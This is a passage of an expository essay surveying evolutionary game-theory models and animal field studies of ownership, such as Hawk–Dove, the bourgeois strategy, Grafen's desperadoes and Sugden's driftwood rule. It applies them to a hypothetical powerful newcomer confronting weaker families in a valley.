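A South American spider, *Parawixia bistriata*, provides a better example of bourgeois behaviour, at least early in the evening. These spiders spend the day clustered together, and at sunset each builds its own web on a shared framework of silk. When another spider comes too close, the builder bounces up and down. *Bourgeois Behavior and Freeloading in the Colonial Orb Web Spider Parawixia bistriata* reports that the intruder left without a fight in 93 per cent of cases.

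This restraint depends on the availability of vacant sites. Once all the sites are taken, according to the University of Sussex's *Colonial Spiders*, spiders without a web ignore the bouncing and wait at the edge of another spider's web. Occasionally they sneak in and share a large insect with the resident. An intruder loses little by leaving an occupied site if it can find a vacant one, but may go hungry if it can't.

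Great tits seem to fight harder for a territory the longer they have held it. Krebs (1982), in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed resident pairs, waited for replacements to move in, and then released the original residents. The contests were longer and more physical than ordinary disputes between residents and intruders. They were fiercer the longer the replacements had been there, up to a point, and then became less fierce. That pattern could fit a convention if the worst fights happen when it is least clear which pair is the owner. But the replacements' chance of winning also grew with time, as it would if birds valued a territory more after getting to know it.

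Researchers have found very few candidates for the anti-bourgeois strategy. The best known is a tiny Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*, that lives in the dark on the undersides of rocks. According to *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998), J. Wesley Burgess found that a spider driven from its hiding place often enters another's. The resident leaves without attacking and may displace another spider in turn, until one of them finds an empty retreat. This looks like a rule that intruders win, but nobody had measured how well an owner would do in a fight, and the article presents the explanation as conjecture. Kokko and colleagues knew of only one other species in which intruders systematically won, the goldeye, a fish observed in captivity.

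How often resident white-eared hummingbirds win depends on what counts as winning. For *Residency in white-eared hummingbirds (Hylocharis leucotis) and its effect in territorial contest* (2016), Mendiola-Islas, Lara and colleagues watched 20 males defend patches of flowers in a Mexican forest. In 160 hours they recorded 197 intrusions, and no resident lost his territory. Intruders of the same species sometimes fed for a while before the resident drove them out.

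The other 87 intrusions were by two larger species, one of them about twice the residents' weight. These birds often kept feeding when the resident tried to chase them off, but they did not take over the territories. Residents chased half of the intruders of their own species and 37 per cent of the larger birds, though that difference could be due to chance. The larger birds mostly fed along routes between scattered flowers instead of defending territories, so they may have wanted the nectar but not the territory.

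Because the researchers didn't remove any residents, they couldn't tell whether ownership itself gave the hummingbirds an advantage. The males that held territories may simply have been the best at defending them.

### How much convention is left

Maynard Smith was not persuaded by studies that found owners had more to gain. He thought field workers had tried hard to prove him wrong, but that their findings were usually irrelevant because ownership would settle contests even if both animals valued the resource equally. He was right that an advantage can exist without deciding the contest. But if owners usually have an advantage, their victories aren't evidence for a convention, since strength or motivation could produce the same result.

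Animals can also avoid fighting by comparing their strength. Funnel-web spiders fight over webs. Early in a contest they vibrate the web, which reveals which spider is heavier, and the lighter one retreats. Maynard Smith reports that gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can turn a likely loser into a winner. Contests like these end peacefully because one animal expects to lose, and would do so even if both animals ignored ownership.

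Kokko and colleagues reviewed studies of animals from sea urchins to elephant seals and found the evidence inconclusive. Most studies that compared ownership with fighting ability concluded that ability mattered more. Strong effects of ownership appeared most often when the contestants were similar in size, when strong animals tended to become owners, or when ownership made an animal stronger, as holding a burrow does.

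Most researchers record who wins a fight, whereas the theory is about who is willing to start one. A desperate intruder may attack an owner even if it will probably lose, so owners could win most fights even when intruders have no respect for ownership. Researchers can also miss respect that does exist, because an intruder that follows the bourgeois strategy leaves without fighting. In one study of mouthbrooding cichlid fish, the researcher left out the 95 per cent of encounters in which the intruder retreated without a fight.

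In *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012) varied the size and residency of tawny dragons, an Australian lizard. Residency best predicted which lizard would start a fight. Size, residency and starting the fight all affected which one won.

Kokko and colleagues propose testing pairs with many different gaps in strength and estimating how often the owner would win if both were equally strong. If the owner would win more than half the time, ownership makes a difference beyond strength. This would be a clear improvement on counting victories, though an owner might still win an equal fight because it valued the territory more.

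They also argue that evidence of unequal strength doesn't rule out an underlying convention. In one version of their model, which includes births, deaths and vacancies as well as fights, intruders challenged owners in about 40 per cent of encounters when all animals were equally strong. When some were stronger and always beat the weak, strong animals accumulated as owners and intruders challenged owners in about 23 per cent of encounters. Unequal strength therefore increased a respect for ownership that already existed among equals. The model shows that a convention and an advantage in strength can work together, but not that they do in any particular species.

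Leimar and McNamara, writing 17 years later, think that owners win mainly because they are better fighters or more motivated. Their view is safer given the field evidence. The bourgeois strategy still works in theory, because equally matched animals with equal stakes could use ownership to avoid fighting. But none of the species described here clearly does so without help from differences in strength or motivation. Human property may not need the same help, since people can remember who farmed a field last year and tell a stranger about it.

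If owners in nature usually keep what they have because they are stronger or more motivated, animals give a weak owner little reason to expect a strong intruder to back down. Mantis shrimps are a partial exception. They live in cavities in coral rubble, and after moulting they are too soft to fight. American Scientist reports that they then threaten intruders more often than usual, and often scare off much stronger animals. The bluff works because an intruder can't see that the owner has just moulted. The families in the valley could try the same bluff, but only against a newcomer that didn't know how weak they were.

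## When one side is stronger or always loses, 1976–2019

In the Hawk–Dove game, an intruder leaves an owner alone because it has an even chance of losing a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker also worked out what happens when the odds are uneven. They wrote that two contestants can differ in what they stand to gain, in fighting ability, or in some way that affects neither. A bird that has explored a territory and built a nest there has more to gain by keeping it than a stranger has by taking it. A large ram is likely to beat a small one. Arriving first may be the third kind of difference, called uncorrelated, if it gives an animal neither advantage.

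Their best example of an almost uncorrelated difference is an experiment by Kummer on hamadryas baboons, whose males keep particular females permanently. Kummer put a male and an unfamiliar female together for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When he let the second male in, it left the pair alone. Later he swapped the males' roles and used a different female, and again the latecomer left the pair alone. Superior strength can't explain both results, because each male gave way to the other.

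### How strong an intruder must be

The point at which strength overrides ownership is easy to calculate. As an illustration, take the earlier figures, with a resource worth *V* = 4 and an injury costing *C* = 10. An intruder meets an owner who is certain to fight. The intruder wins with probability *q* and suffers the injury otherwise, so attacking earns it *qV* − (1 − *q*)*C* on average. Leaving earns it 0. It therefore does better to leave only if

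*qV* < (1 − *q*)*C*, which simplifies to *q* < *C*/(*V* + *C*).

Here the threshold is 10/14, or about 0.71.

| Intruder's chance of winning | Average payoff from attacking |
|---|---|
| 50% | −3 |
| 70% | −0.2 |
| 80% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 4 |

Maynard Smith and Parker derived the same threshold, in different notation, for contests in which the larger animal gives way to the smaller. A population that follows this odd rule is stable only below the threshold, while one in which the larger animal always wins is stable on either side of it. They doubted that the odd rule occurs in nature. It requires that injuries be serious and that the animals know for certain which of them is larger, but also that size be a poor guide to which would win a fight. Even then, a population is more likely to arrive at the rule that favours the stronger animal.

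Whether an intruder attacks depends on what it could gain or lose as well as its chance of winning. A starving intruder that values the grain at 30 will attack whenever its chance of winning is above one in four. An intruder that can grow its own grain might value a barn at only 0.1, and it would leave a determined owner alone unless it was about 99 per cent sure of winning. Owners can also deter a much stronger intruder by making defeat disastrous. If defeat meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, an intruder that valued the barn at 4 would need a chance of at least 99.6 per cent. But if the intruder is certain to win (*q* = 1), the size of that loss is irrelevant, and any gain makes taking worthwhile.

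The calculation makes owners look more secure than they are because it assumes that they will fight whatever the odds. If the intruder has a 70 per cent chance of winning, an owner who fights averages 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.8, while one who runs away gets 0. An animal may have inherited a tendency to fight for what it holds, and intruders may keep away because of it. But a farmer who thinks about the odds will probably run, and an intruder who expects this has no reason to respect his farm.

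The two sides may not know the odds at the start. Maynard Smith and Parker imagined two rams butting heads for a prize worth 10. The loser of each round suffers damage, which starts at 1 and doubles each time, and then decides whether to go on. When the rams are evenly matched, 28 per cent give up if they lose the first round, and the rest continue until they lose in the fourth. When the stronger ram has a 95 per cent chance of winning each round, any ram that loses the first round gives up. A newcomer that doesn't know the odds might therefore be cautious at first, but one easy victory could end its caution.

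### Losses that third parties impose

People other than the owner may also impose a loss *L* on anyone who attacks the owner, whether or not the attack succeeds. The intruder then holds back if *qV* − (1 − *q*)*C* is less than *L*, which raises the threshold to (*C* + *L*)/(*V* + *C*). With *L* = 2, it rises from 0.71 to 0.86. An intruder that is certain to win gets *V* − *L* by attacking, so it holds back only if *L* is greater than *V*.

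This is how most weak owners keep their property in practice. The police protect a frail widow's house from burglars, and the threat of losing other customers helps protect it from a dishonest builder. But the people who impose the loss must be able to hurt the intruder. The families in the valley can't, but a second newcomer about as strong as the first could, and so could anyone who controlled something the first one needed.

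The penalty must also grow with the value of what the newcomer can take. A penalty that protects one barn worth 4 won't protect a hundred such barns if the newcomer can take them all at once and suffer it only once.

### Grafen's desperadoes

So far *V* and *C* have been fixed numbers. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argued that they depend on what everyone else does. In a population that respects ownership, the winner of a territory can expect to keep it for a long time, so winning is worth more. Losing a fight also costs an intruder less, because if it retreats instead, it may never find a vacant territory. An intruder that needs a territory to breed and is unlikely to find a vacant one loses almost no expected offspring by dying in a fight.

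Suppose a territory is worth ten offspring, only owners breed, and the loser of a fight always dies. An intruder has a chance *q* of winning a fight, and if it leaves instead, it has a chance *r* of finding a vacancy later. Attacking gives it 10*q* offspring on average and leaving gives it 10*r*, so it should attack whenever *q* is greater than *r*. If vacancies are plentiful and *r* is 0.8, an intruder with an even chance of winning should leave. If *r* is 0.1, even an intruder with a one in five chance should fight. As *r* approaches zero, every intruder with any chance of winning should fight, so intruders stop respecting ownership.

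Grafen called this the desperado effect. It arises from what he called divisive asymmetries, differences that make the same individuals lose every time, at least from some point in their lives. Adult size is divisive because the smallest animal would lose every contest decided by size. Age is not divisive if the old win, because a young animal that waits will become old. A rule that favoured the young would be divisive, since an animal past its prime could expect only more defeats and would have no reason to avoid a dangerous fight.

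Ownership is divisive when territories last, when animals can't breed without one and when few are vacant. The speckled wood butterflies met none of these conditions, because patches of sunlight come and go all day. Grafen concluded that animals may settle small disputes by ownership but will fight over anything that decides whether they breed. Owners could still seem to win most contests. A landless animal might visit many territories to look for a vacancy or a weak owner. It might retreat from nearly all the owners it met because they were too strong, then fight a weaker one in earnest. An observer who counted the retreats as defeats would wrongly conclude that the animal respected ownership.

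Human latecomers can be in the same position. A young couple might reach the valley when every field has an owner and nobody will sell them land, rent it to them or hire them. Under the families' rule they will starve, so they have good reason to try to seize a field even if they will probably fail. The families can remove that reason and keep the rule by letting the couple earn wages and save for a field. The couple would then resemble Grafen's young animals, who do badly now but can expect to do better later. Property can therefore survive a very unequal start more easily than it can survive a permanent class of people who cannot own anything.

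The powerful newcomer is not a desperado, since it can live well without the families' fields, but if it took everything, it would make the families desperadoes. Suppose they had a one in twenty chance of driving it out and recovering the valley, and would die if they failed. By the same arithmetic, they should try unless the life it left them was worth more than a twentieth of what they had lost. A newcomer that wanted to avoid even this small danger would have a reason to leave them slightly more than that. If they had no chance, it wouldn't need to leave them anything.

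### What happens to the number of challengers

Kokko and colleagues agreed that the value of owning a territory depends on how others behave, but showed that respect for ownership can survive this. In their model, some animals own territories and breed, while the others, called floaters, look for a territory. A floater that finds an owner can challenge it or move on and wait for a vacancy. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser may die. The model calculates the number of floaters from births and deaths instead of fixing it in advance.

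Owners produce one offspring per unit of time. Apart from fights, owners die at rate *T* and floaters at rate *F*. Each floater inspects *s* owned territories per unit of time, and the loser of a fight dies with probability *d*. The number of floaters for each territory then settles at:

- (1 − *T*)/*F* if floaters never challenge owners;
- (1 − *T*)/(*F* + *sd*) if floaters always challenge and owners always fight back.

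In one example, *T* and *F* are both 0.5, *s* is 10 and *d* is 0.5. Without fighting, there is one floater for every territory. If floaters always challenge, so many die that there is only one for every eleven territories. A floater that refuses to fight then has far fewer rivals when an owner dies. The more the others fight, the better it does by waiting, so the population settles at a point where floaters challenge owners only some of the time. Owners have no similar reason to fight less, because with fewer challengers they can expect to hold a territory for longer, which makes it more worth defending.

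To see how often respect would evolve, Kokko and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 random combinations of death rates, inspection rates and dangers. Each run began with a population in which everyone always fought. In 398 runs the population stayed that way, and in 592 it developed full or partial respect for owners. In the other 10, intruders took over without a fight. These figures depend on the ranges the values were drawn from, so they don't measure how common respect is in nature, but they show that Grafen's outcome is one of several. That outcome is most likely when floaters die young and find few territories, owners live long, and fights seldom kill.

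Differences in strength made floaters more cautious but changed these results surprisingly little. In one case, these differences produced partial respect for owners where there had been none, but floaters still challenged owners in 78 per cent of encounters.

In the model, strong animals were as likely as weak ones to be born landless, and they still had to fear other strong animals. A floater holds back because it may die in a fight and may get a territory by waiting. The newcomer in the valley does not face that risk and would gain nothing by waiting for what it could take immediately.

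### Property among the strong

The same threshold can protect some owners but not others. Suppose a population contains a strong class and a weak class. Members of the same class are evenly matched, but a strong individual beats a weak one 95 per cent of the time. With the earlier values of *V* and *C*, an intruder that attacks a determined owner can expect the following:

| Intruder | Owner | Intruder's chance of winning | Average payoff from attacking |
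|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 50% | −3 |
| Strong | Weak | 95% | 3.3 |
| Weak | Weak | 50% | −3 |
| Weak | Strong | 5% | −9.3 |

If owners of equal strength will fight for what they hold, a strong individual does best to leave other strong owners alone and rob the weak. Nobody gains by abandoning this policy on their own, so it is an equilibrium. The weak respect one another's property for the same reason. Property exists within each class, but the strong have no reason to extend it to the weak. The weak have good reason to dislike this, but when their odds of winning a fight are one in twenty, they can do little about it unless they are desperate.

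The strong might behave better if they expected to be weak at times, as in Vanderschraaf's game. The boundary between strong and weak must also be clear, since a strong intruder that mistakes a strong owner for a weak one will end up in a damaging fight.

### The jungle economy

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) describe a society where strength alone determines who gets what. People are ranked by strength, the ranking is known, and anyone can take anything from a weaker person at no loss to themselves. The society is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything they could take, either from a weaker person or from a pile of unclaimed goods.

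Suppose Ann is stronger than Ben, and Ben is stronger than Cal. All three prefer a farmhouse to a cottage and a cottage to a hut, and each can use only one house. Ann gets the farmhouse, Ben the cottage and Cal the hut. Ben would like the farmhouse but can't take it, and Ann has no use for the cottage. The result is peaceful and Pareto efficient. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an efficient equilibrium of this kind also exists with many people and many divisible goods.

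If a newcomer stronger than Ann arrives and likes the farmhouse, the newcomer takes it. Ann then takes the cottage, Ben takes the hut and Cal has nowhere to live. The new arrangement is as peaceful and efficient as the old one, but that does not help Cal. Even before the newcomer came, Cal possessed the hut but did not own it, because Ann or Ben, who are both stronger, would have taken it if they had liked it better than their own house.

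Ann and Ben also have no convention of property between them. The model ranks Ann as stronger, so Ben leaves her house alone because he is too weak to take it, and Ann leaves his alone because hers is better. Mutual respect requires people who could do each other some harm, like the evenly matched members of the strong class. The jungle model also leaves out alliances, though weak people often protect themselves by joining forces.

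The most important assumption in Piccione and Rubinstein's model is that everyone can consume only so much. They acknowledge that without this limit, the strongest person would take everything. They think the limit is reasonable for basic needs but not for wealth, which people may want without end for status or influence. The weak get what is left when the strong have had enough, so a newcomer that could always use more land would leave the families none.

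The strong may do better still by combining force with trade. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) studies two people, the stronger of whom can seize some goods but not others. The two then bargain over everything, so the stronger person chooses what to seize partly to get better terms. A newcomer that had no need of water might still seize the families' wells and sell the water back to them for land. The families would be better off buying the water than going thirsty, but worse off than if the newcomer had never come. Unlike the stronger person in the model, the newcomer in the valley can seize anything, so the families would have no assurance that it would keep to the bargain.

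### Classes without a difference in strength

One group can get a larger share than another even when neither is stronger. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates people who meet in pairs to divide a piece of property. Each demands 30, 50 or 70 per cent, and if the two demands add up to more than 100 per cent, neither gets anything. People remember what their recent opponents demanded and usually make the demand that would have done best against them, but occasionally they choose at random.

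The simulated people also carried a visible mark, dark or light, that had nothing to do with their abilities. There were 50 people with each mark, and each person remembered 20 encounters. In some runs everyone came to divide everything equally. In one run, after 225 rounds, people shared equally within their own group, but when the groups met, dark people demanded 70 per cent and light people asked for 30. In another run, the dark group again shared equally among themselves and dominated the light group, whose members also constantly disputed with one another.

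Chance events early in a run had set the pattern, and expectations then maintained it. Someone who expects an opponent to demand 70 gets 30 by giving way and nothing by asking for half. A light person would therefore ask for half only if dark opponents had demanded less than 70 in over 60 per cent of remembered encounters. The dark group would be quicker to change. If light people insisted on half in just 6 encounters out of 20, a dark person would average 49 by demanding 70 but get 50 by asking for half. But light people who insisted before then would usually get nothing, so nobody would want to be among the first.

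Axtell and colleagues show that equal division is the most stable pattern in the very long run. This offers little reassurance, because the time needed to reach it grows exponentially with the number of people and the length of their memories. Even with ten people in each group, escapes from the class system were too rare for them to measure. Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, rebuilt the model with more elaborate learning and disputed part of their interpretation. His version predicts that existing biases grow stronger and last, but it does not predict that classes emerge.

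The simulation is about dividing new property, not seizing someone else's. Still, it shows that sharing equally within a group is compatible with taking more than half from outsiders. A history of fair dealing among the newcomers would therefore be poor evidence of how they would treat the families.

### Living off producers

Hartley (2019), in *The continuing evolution of ownership*, models a population with three strategies. Resisters produce a good and fight anyone who demands it. Transferrers produce it and hand it over on demand. Demanders produce nothing and live on what they take from the others.

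A good is worth *v* and costs *c* to produce. A fight costs each side *f*, and the Demander wins it with probability *P*. A Transferrer who hands over the good gets some benefit *b* in return, such as protection from other groups. Hartley finds that Demanders and Transferrers can live together, and keep Resisters out, under two conditions:

1. (1 − *P*)*v* < *f* + *c*, so that resisting a Demander leaves a producer with a net loss.
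2. *b* > *c*, so that a producer who hands over the good still gets back more than it cost to make.

The share of Demanders settles at *c*/*b*. For example, if *v* = 10, *c* = 2, *f* = 4, *b* = 4 and *P* = 0.8, half the population are Demanders. Demanders and Transferrers each average 5, while a Resister who appeared among them would average 2.

With the same numbers, a population of only Resisters could also keep Demanders out, since a Resister there earns 8 and a lone Demander only 4. But as long as nobody makes demands, Transferrers do just as well as Resisters and may become common by chance. Once they make up more than two-thirds of the population, Demanders can earn more than producers. A community could lose its property this way after a long peace, because most of its members were no longer willing to defend it.

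Hartley uses the model to explain what he calls command ownership, in which people hand over goods to those of higher status and may get very little in return. Mesopotamian records from the end of the third millennium BC show that forced labourers and unskilled wage workers received barely enough to live on. Hartley suggests that even those of the lowest status might have gained from belonging to a group that could defend them in a violent age.

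Hartley's model doesn't explain property among the strong, because his Demanders produce nothing that they could take from one another. It does give a ruling class a reason to treat producers tolerably. If *b* fell below *c*, handing goods over would no longer be worthwhile, the producers would disappear, and the Demanders would have nothing to live on. The newcomer in the valley can farm for itself, so it lacks this reason to spare the families.

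## Why the owner wins and not the intruder, 1986–2021

Two peaceful rules are equally stable in the Hawk–Dove game: intruders leave things to their owners, or owners hand things over to whoever arrives. People and animals seem to follow the first rule far more often, and theorists have offered several explanations. Each relies on some feature of the contestants, such as an owner's determination to fight, so it matters whether the newcomer in the valley would share that feature.

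### How one rule gets ahead

*Spontaneous Order* (Sugden, 1989) describes an unwritten rule about driftwood in a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. After a storm, whoever first reached a stretch of shore after high tide could take what he wanted and pile it above the high-tide line. If he put two stones on top of a pile, the wood was his to carry away later. If it was still there after two more high tides, he lost his right to it.

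Sugden wanted to explain how such rules can begin without a designer and last without formal enforcement. Even where a law exists, people may comply for other reasons. He points out that British drivers often break the laws on seat belts, windscreen wipers and sounding the horn at night. Some drive drunk despite heavy penalties, but even they usually keep left.

In *Property*, a chapter first published in 1986, Sugden (2005) asks whether rules of ownership could arise in the same way among people who care only about their own interests. His answer combines Hume's idea of gradual learning from experience, Schelling's focal points and Maynard Smith's contests. In his account, people try things, notice what benefits them and do more of it, rather than working out an equilibrium in advance.

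Suppose people contest fields with the payoffs used earlier for animals, 4 for the field and a loss of 10 for an injury. At first they ignore ownership, and owners and intruders both fight 40 per cent of the time. Then owners happen to start fighting 45 per cent of the time. An intruder now averages 0.45 × (−3) + 0.55 × 4 = 0.85 if he attacks and 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 if he gives way, so intruders learn to give way more often. Once they attack only 35 per cent of the time, an owner averages 1.55 by fighting and 1.3 by giving way, so owners learn to fight more often. Eventually owners always stand firm and intruders always leave.

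If intruders had grown bolder first, the same process would have produced the reverse rule. A small early lead determines which rule becomes established, and Sugden thinks possession tends to have that lead because people notice it easily and can extend it by analogy. Someone who has learned that the first person to a seat keeps it can apply the rule to a parking space or a pile of driftwood, while a rule that gave driftwood to the largest family would be harder to apply to seats.

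Sugden's argument better explains why people use possession to settle disputes than why the possessor wins. The opposite rule, that whoever doesn't have the thing gets it, depends on the same visible fact of who has it. To explain why the owner wins, Sugden also needs something like Hume's claim that the mind already connects a thing with the person who holds it. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about human minds and doesn't follow from the game.

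Krier's *The Evolution of Property Rights* (2008) distinguishes cooperation, in which people work together for a shared purpose, from convergence, in which they reach a result without planning it. Sugden's villagers are an example of convergence. Sugden's lesson is that "a society can be ordered without anyone ordering it", which Crawford (2022) quotes when introducing lawyers to this tradition.

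On Sugden's account, the driftwood rule also acquires moral force once nearly everyone follows it, so the villagers resent anyone who takes a marked pile, even if the pile isn't theirs. But the reverse rule would acquire moral force in the same way, because its payoffs are the same with the roles swapped. If everyone followed it, a late arrival would expect the wood and resent a gatherer who refused to give it up.

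### Whether owners want the thing more

Another explanation is that an owner fights harder because owning a thing makes him value it more, which psychologists call the endowment effect. *The evolution of private property* (Gintis 2007) combines the Hawk–Dove game with the war of attrition, a contest that wears down both sides until one gives up. The intruder does best to leave at once if he can tell that the owner will hold out longer.

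Bet On It's *Gintis on the Evolution of Private Property* quotes Gintis's example of two sparrows that spent days building a nest in his garden. The nest would be just as useful to another pair, who, if equally strong, would have an even chance of winning it in a fight. But if stealing were worthwhile, no sparrow would build. An extra attachment to their own nests would solve this problem.

Gintis also cites observations of children at a day care centre. Eleven toddlers aged one to two tried to take things from one another 11.7 times an hour, and 13 preschoolers aged about three and a half did so 5.4 times an hour. In both groups, a child was more likely to succeed if he was dominant or had played with the object in the previous minute. Whether the other child resisted depended mainly on dominance among the toddlers, but among the preschoolers it depended mainly on whether the taker had just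 had the object. The older children therefore seemed to accept other children's claims, though by that age adults had presumably spent years telling them whose turn it was.

Eswaran and Neary (2013), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, object that owners and intruders in Gintis's model choose the same level of effort, so the model doesn't produce the owners' extra determination it is supposed to explain. Gintis argues separately that populations that respect owners will have higher average payoffs and come to dominate when resources are scarce, but this argument relies on competition between whole populations.

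In Eswaran and Neary's own model, some people get a chance to produce something, for example by hunting a hare, and others try to take part of it. Each side gets a portion equal to its share of the total effort spent on the contest. Natural selection determines how much people feel a thing is worth, which can differ from how much it helps them survive. Selection can also make the same person value a thing differently as a producer than as an interloper. If a producer values the hare four times as much as his rival does, he fights twice as hard and keeps two-thirds of it.

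Valuing the catch more benefits a producer by making him hunt harder and fight harder to keep it. An interloper benefits only from fighting harder. Producers therefore evolve to value the catch more than interlopers do. The model improves on the Hawk–Dove game because it has no stable outcome in which interlopers value the catch more.

The advantage is small, however. If twice the effort produces twice the output and every producer faces a rival, the valuations are about 0.92 for the producer and 0.65 for the interloper, and the producer keeps about 54 per cent. His share never rises above about 56 per cent in this version of the model. That may explain why people fight hard for what they have made, but hardly why their neighbours leave it alone.

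Possessing a thing one didn't produce gives an advantage only if holding it makes it easier to keep. Eswaran and Neary think holding often does this, because the holder can defend the thing, hide it or eat it. They also assume that each side can see how much the other wants it. They acknowledge research showing that when rivals can't see this, valuing a thing above its worth has no strategic use and doesn't evolve.

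### Whether the reverse rule works badly

The reverse rule, under which the owner gives way to the intruder, looks inconvenient. If Ann takes Ben's field on Monday, she becomes the owner and Ben can take it back on Tuesday. Suppose they meet ten times and lose a combined 0.5 at each handover. They lose 5 in total over a field worth 4. Under the usual rule, Ben would have kept the field and neither would have had to move.

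Theorists have built this endless swapping into the Hawk–Dove game by letting the same two animals meet again. If they are likely enough to do so, and if fighting does enough harm compared with moving in and out, respect for owners becomes the only stable convention. Otherwise the reverse rule, under which owners give way to intruders, can survive although it is wasteful. An owner who refuses to leave when everyone else follows that rule ends up in a fight, because the intruder expects him to go. People can also be stuck with a bad convention because no one gains by being the first to abandon it.

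The reverse rule can also be unclear, because a field usually has one possessor but several people may want it. With one owner and two rivals, "the owner gives it up" doesn't settle which rival gets the field, whereas "the owner keeps it" leaves only one possible winner. Suppose each of the three has an equal chance of getting the field if nobody fights. Under the earlier payoffs, if the owner always gave way, each rival would attack about 47 per cent of the time, so the rivals would fight each other in about 22 per cent of contests.

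When more than two people compete for something and sometimes make mistakes, those mistakes make some rules less stable than others. If fighting would do a lot of harm compared with the value of the prize, the rule that favours the smaller side lasts, and in a property dispute that side is usually the single possessor. If fighting would do little harm, the rule that favours the more numerous rivals lasts instead. This explanation therefore applies best to things that aren't worth a serious fight.

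### A reputation for fighting back

Owners may also be safe because people know they fight back. Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, model a passer-by who can take an owner's goods or leave them. If he takes them, the owner can yield or fight. Suppose the goods are worth 1 and a fight does each side 1.5 of damage on average. An owner who has lost the goods is better off yielding, so a threat to fight is not credible if the two will never meet again and nobody else is watching.

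Reputation can make it worth fighting. In the model, a passer-by can pay 0.1 to learn whether the owner fought or yielded the last time someone took his goods. If a share *f* of owners always fight and the rest always yield, the passer-by's choices pay as follows:

- always taking averages 1 − 2.5*f*;
- checking first and taking only from yielders averages 0.9 − *f*;
- leaving everyone alone gives 0.

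Checking is best when between about 7 and 90 per cent of owners fight. While enough people check, an owner who fights avoids later thefts, so more owners learn to fight. Once more than 90 per cent do, people do better to leave owners alone without checking. In one simulation of 10,000 agents with these values, about 70 per cent ended up respecting owners without checking, and about 20 per cent checked.

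More information about owners makes them less safe. When passers-by could see an owner's last 35 responses, owners learned to fight about 40 per cent of the time, just enough to make taking unprofitable. Since owners all had similar records, passers-by stopped checking them and left owners alone. Owners who always yielded then lost nothing and became common. Theft returned, and eventually nearly all passers-by took and nearly all owners yielded.

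The reverse rule, under which every intruder takes and every owner yields, is also the model's only evolutionarily stable strategy. Berger and De Silva's case for property is that populations seldom adopt this rule when information is easy to get and fighting does serious harm. They argue that this may be why people so rarely follow the reverse rule, though they can't rule that outcome out.

### When people choose whom to visit

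In all these models, individuals meet at random. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) instead let simulated agents learn whom to visit. In each round, every agent visits another, and both host and visitor play Hawk or Dove. A Hawk gets 1 against a Dove, and two Hawks get 0 each. In one set of payoffs, two Doves get 0.6 each and a Dove that meets a Hawk gets 0.2. Agents more often repeat choices that have brought them higher payoffs. They learn how to behave as hosts separately from how to behave as visitors, and hosts can't choose who visits them.

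When visits were random and the payoffs favoured neither role, the owner's rule and its reverse each evolved about half the time. When agents could learn whom to visit, the reverse rule was by far the most common outcome. In populations of both 20 and 2,000, it often evolved even when the owner's rule would have given somewhat higher payoffs.

It begins when one agent happens to play Dove as a host. Visitors do well there by playing Hawk, so they return more often and others join them. The host gets a little from each visit and keeps playing Dove. In time such hosts discover one another and learn to play Hawk when they visit. Once a few agents play Dove as hosts and Hawk as visitors, the rest soon learn to do the same.

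Foley and colleagues compare the result to the customs of hosts and guests. A host who gives a visitor the best chair still has his house afterwards. In the model, too, nobody loses his home for good or starves after giving way. Foley and colleagues expect the results to change if either could happen. They conclude that ownership is probably widespread because holding a territory is valuable in itself, and that avoiding fights is not enough to explain how common ownership is.

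Rory Smead and Patrick Forber argue in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2020) that ownership can be a true convention when little is at stake, since the reverse rule would serve as well, but that it rarely evolves in such cases. Ownership predominates when a great deal is at stake, but it is then no longer purely conventional. For example, if a family would starve without its field, the rule "give your field to any visitor" would not be a workable alternative.

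High stakes don't always help owners, though. Grafen's landless animals attack because a territory matters as much to them as to its owner, and when several rivals want something valuable, fighting can be worth the risk. High stakes protect an owner when they give him a reason to fight that his rival lacks. The harm done by disputes matters too. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson describe a virtual world they built, where people respected first arrival when food lay in patches but not when it was spread evenly and harmful fights were rare.

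Smead and Forber suggest that a convention of ownership can begin for reasons other than convention. People might first leave fields alone because farmers would fight desperately for them, and later extend the habit to umbrellas and library seats, which nobody would risk injury to keep. This fits Sugden's point about analogy and explains how possession could gain its early lead. It also makes the origin of property depend on owners being dangerous to rob.

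### Possession or property

Hodgson, who reserves the word "property" for legal rights, objects that such models, including Gintis's, explain only possession. He thinks the difference affects behaviour and so is more than a dispute about words, because people also obey laws that they regard as legitimate or morally right. He cites Tom Tyler's survey of several hundred people in Chicago, which found that calculations of gain and loss had relatively little effect on whether people obeyed the law. Their sense of obligation mattered more, and a model in which people respond only to the odds of winning a fight leaves it out.

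The driftwood rule is the best reply, because it gave a gatherer more than possession, even if no court would have enforced it. His pile was still his when he had gone home to dinner and no longer controlled it. Hodgson himself quotes the jurist Antony Honoré, who wrote that a legal system must have rules for "how ownership is acquired and lost". The village had such rules without a state to make them. A man acquired the wood by arriving first, marked it with two stones and lost it after two more tides.

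Law can also build on such rules. Smith (2014), in *The Elements of Possession*, treats property law as building on possession, a "first cut" that connects people with things and gives others duties to keep off. Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, extends the bourgeois strategy to buying and selling, and finds that owners who trade outperform owners who don't. But Yee doesn't include the reverse rule as a possible strategy, so the model can't explain why ownership beat it.

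Bet On It offers black markets as further evidence, since people there own and sell goods that governments forbid them to own. Threats of violence often help them do this, however, so black markets are better evidence that property can exist without law than that it can exist without force.

Hodgson's objection therefore succeeds against models in which a thing is safe only while its holder can fight for it. It is weaker against Sugden, whose villagers respect absent owners and resent thieves. Sugden's account still requires people to have grown up with the rule or dealt with one another long enough to learn it.

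### A newcomer without the usual reasons

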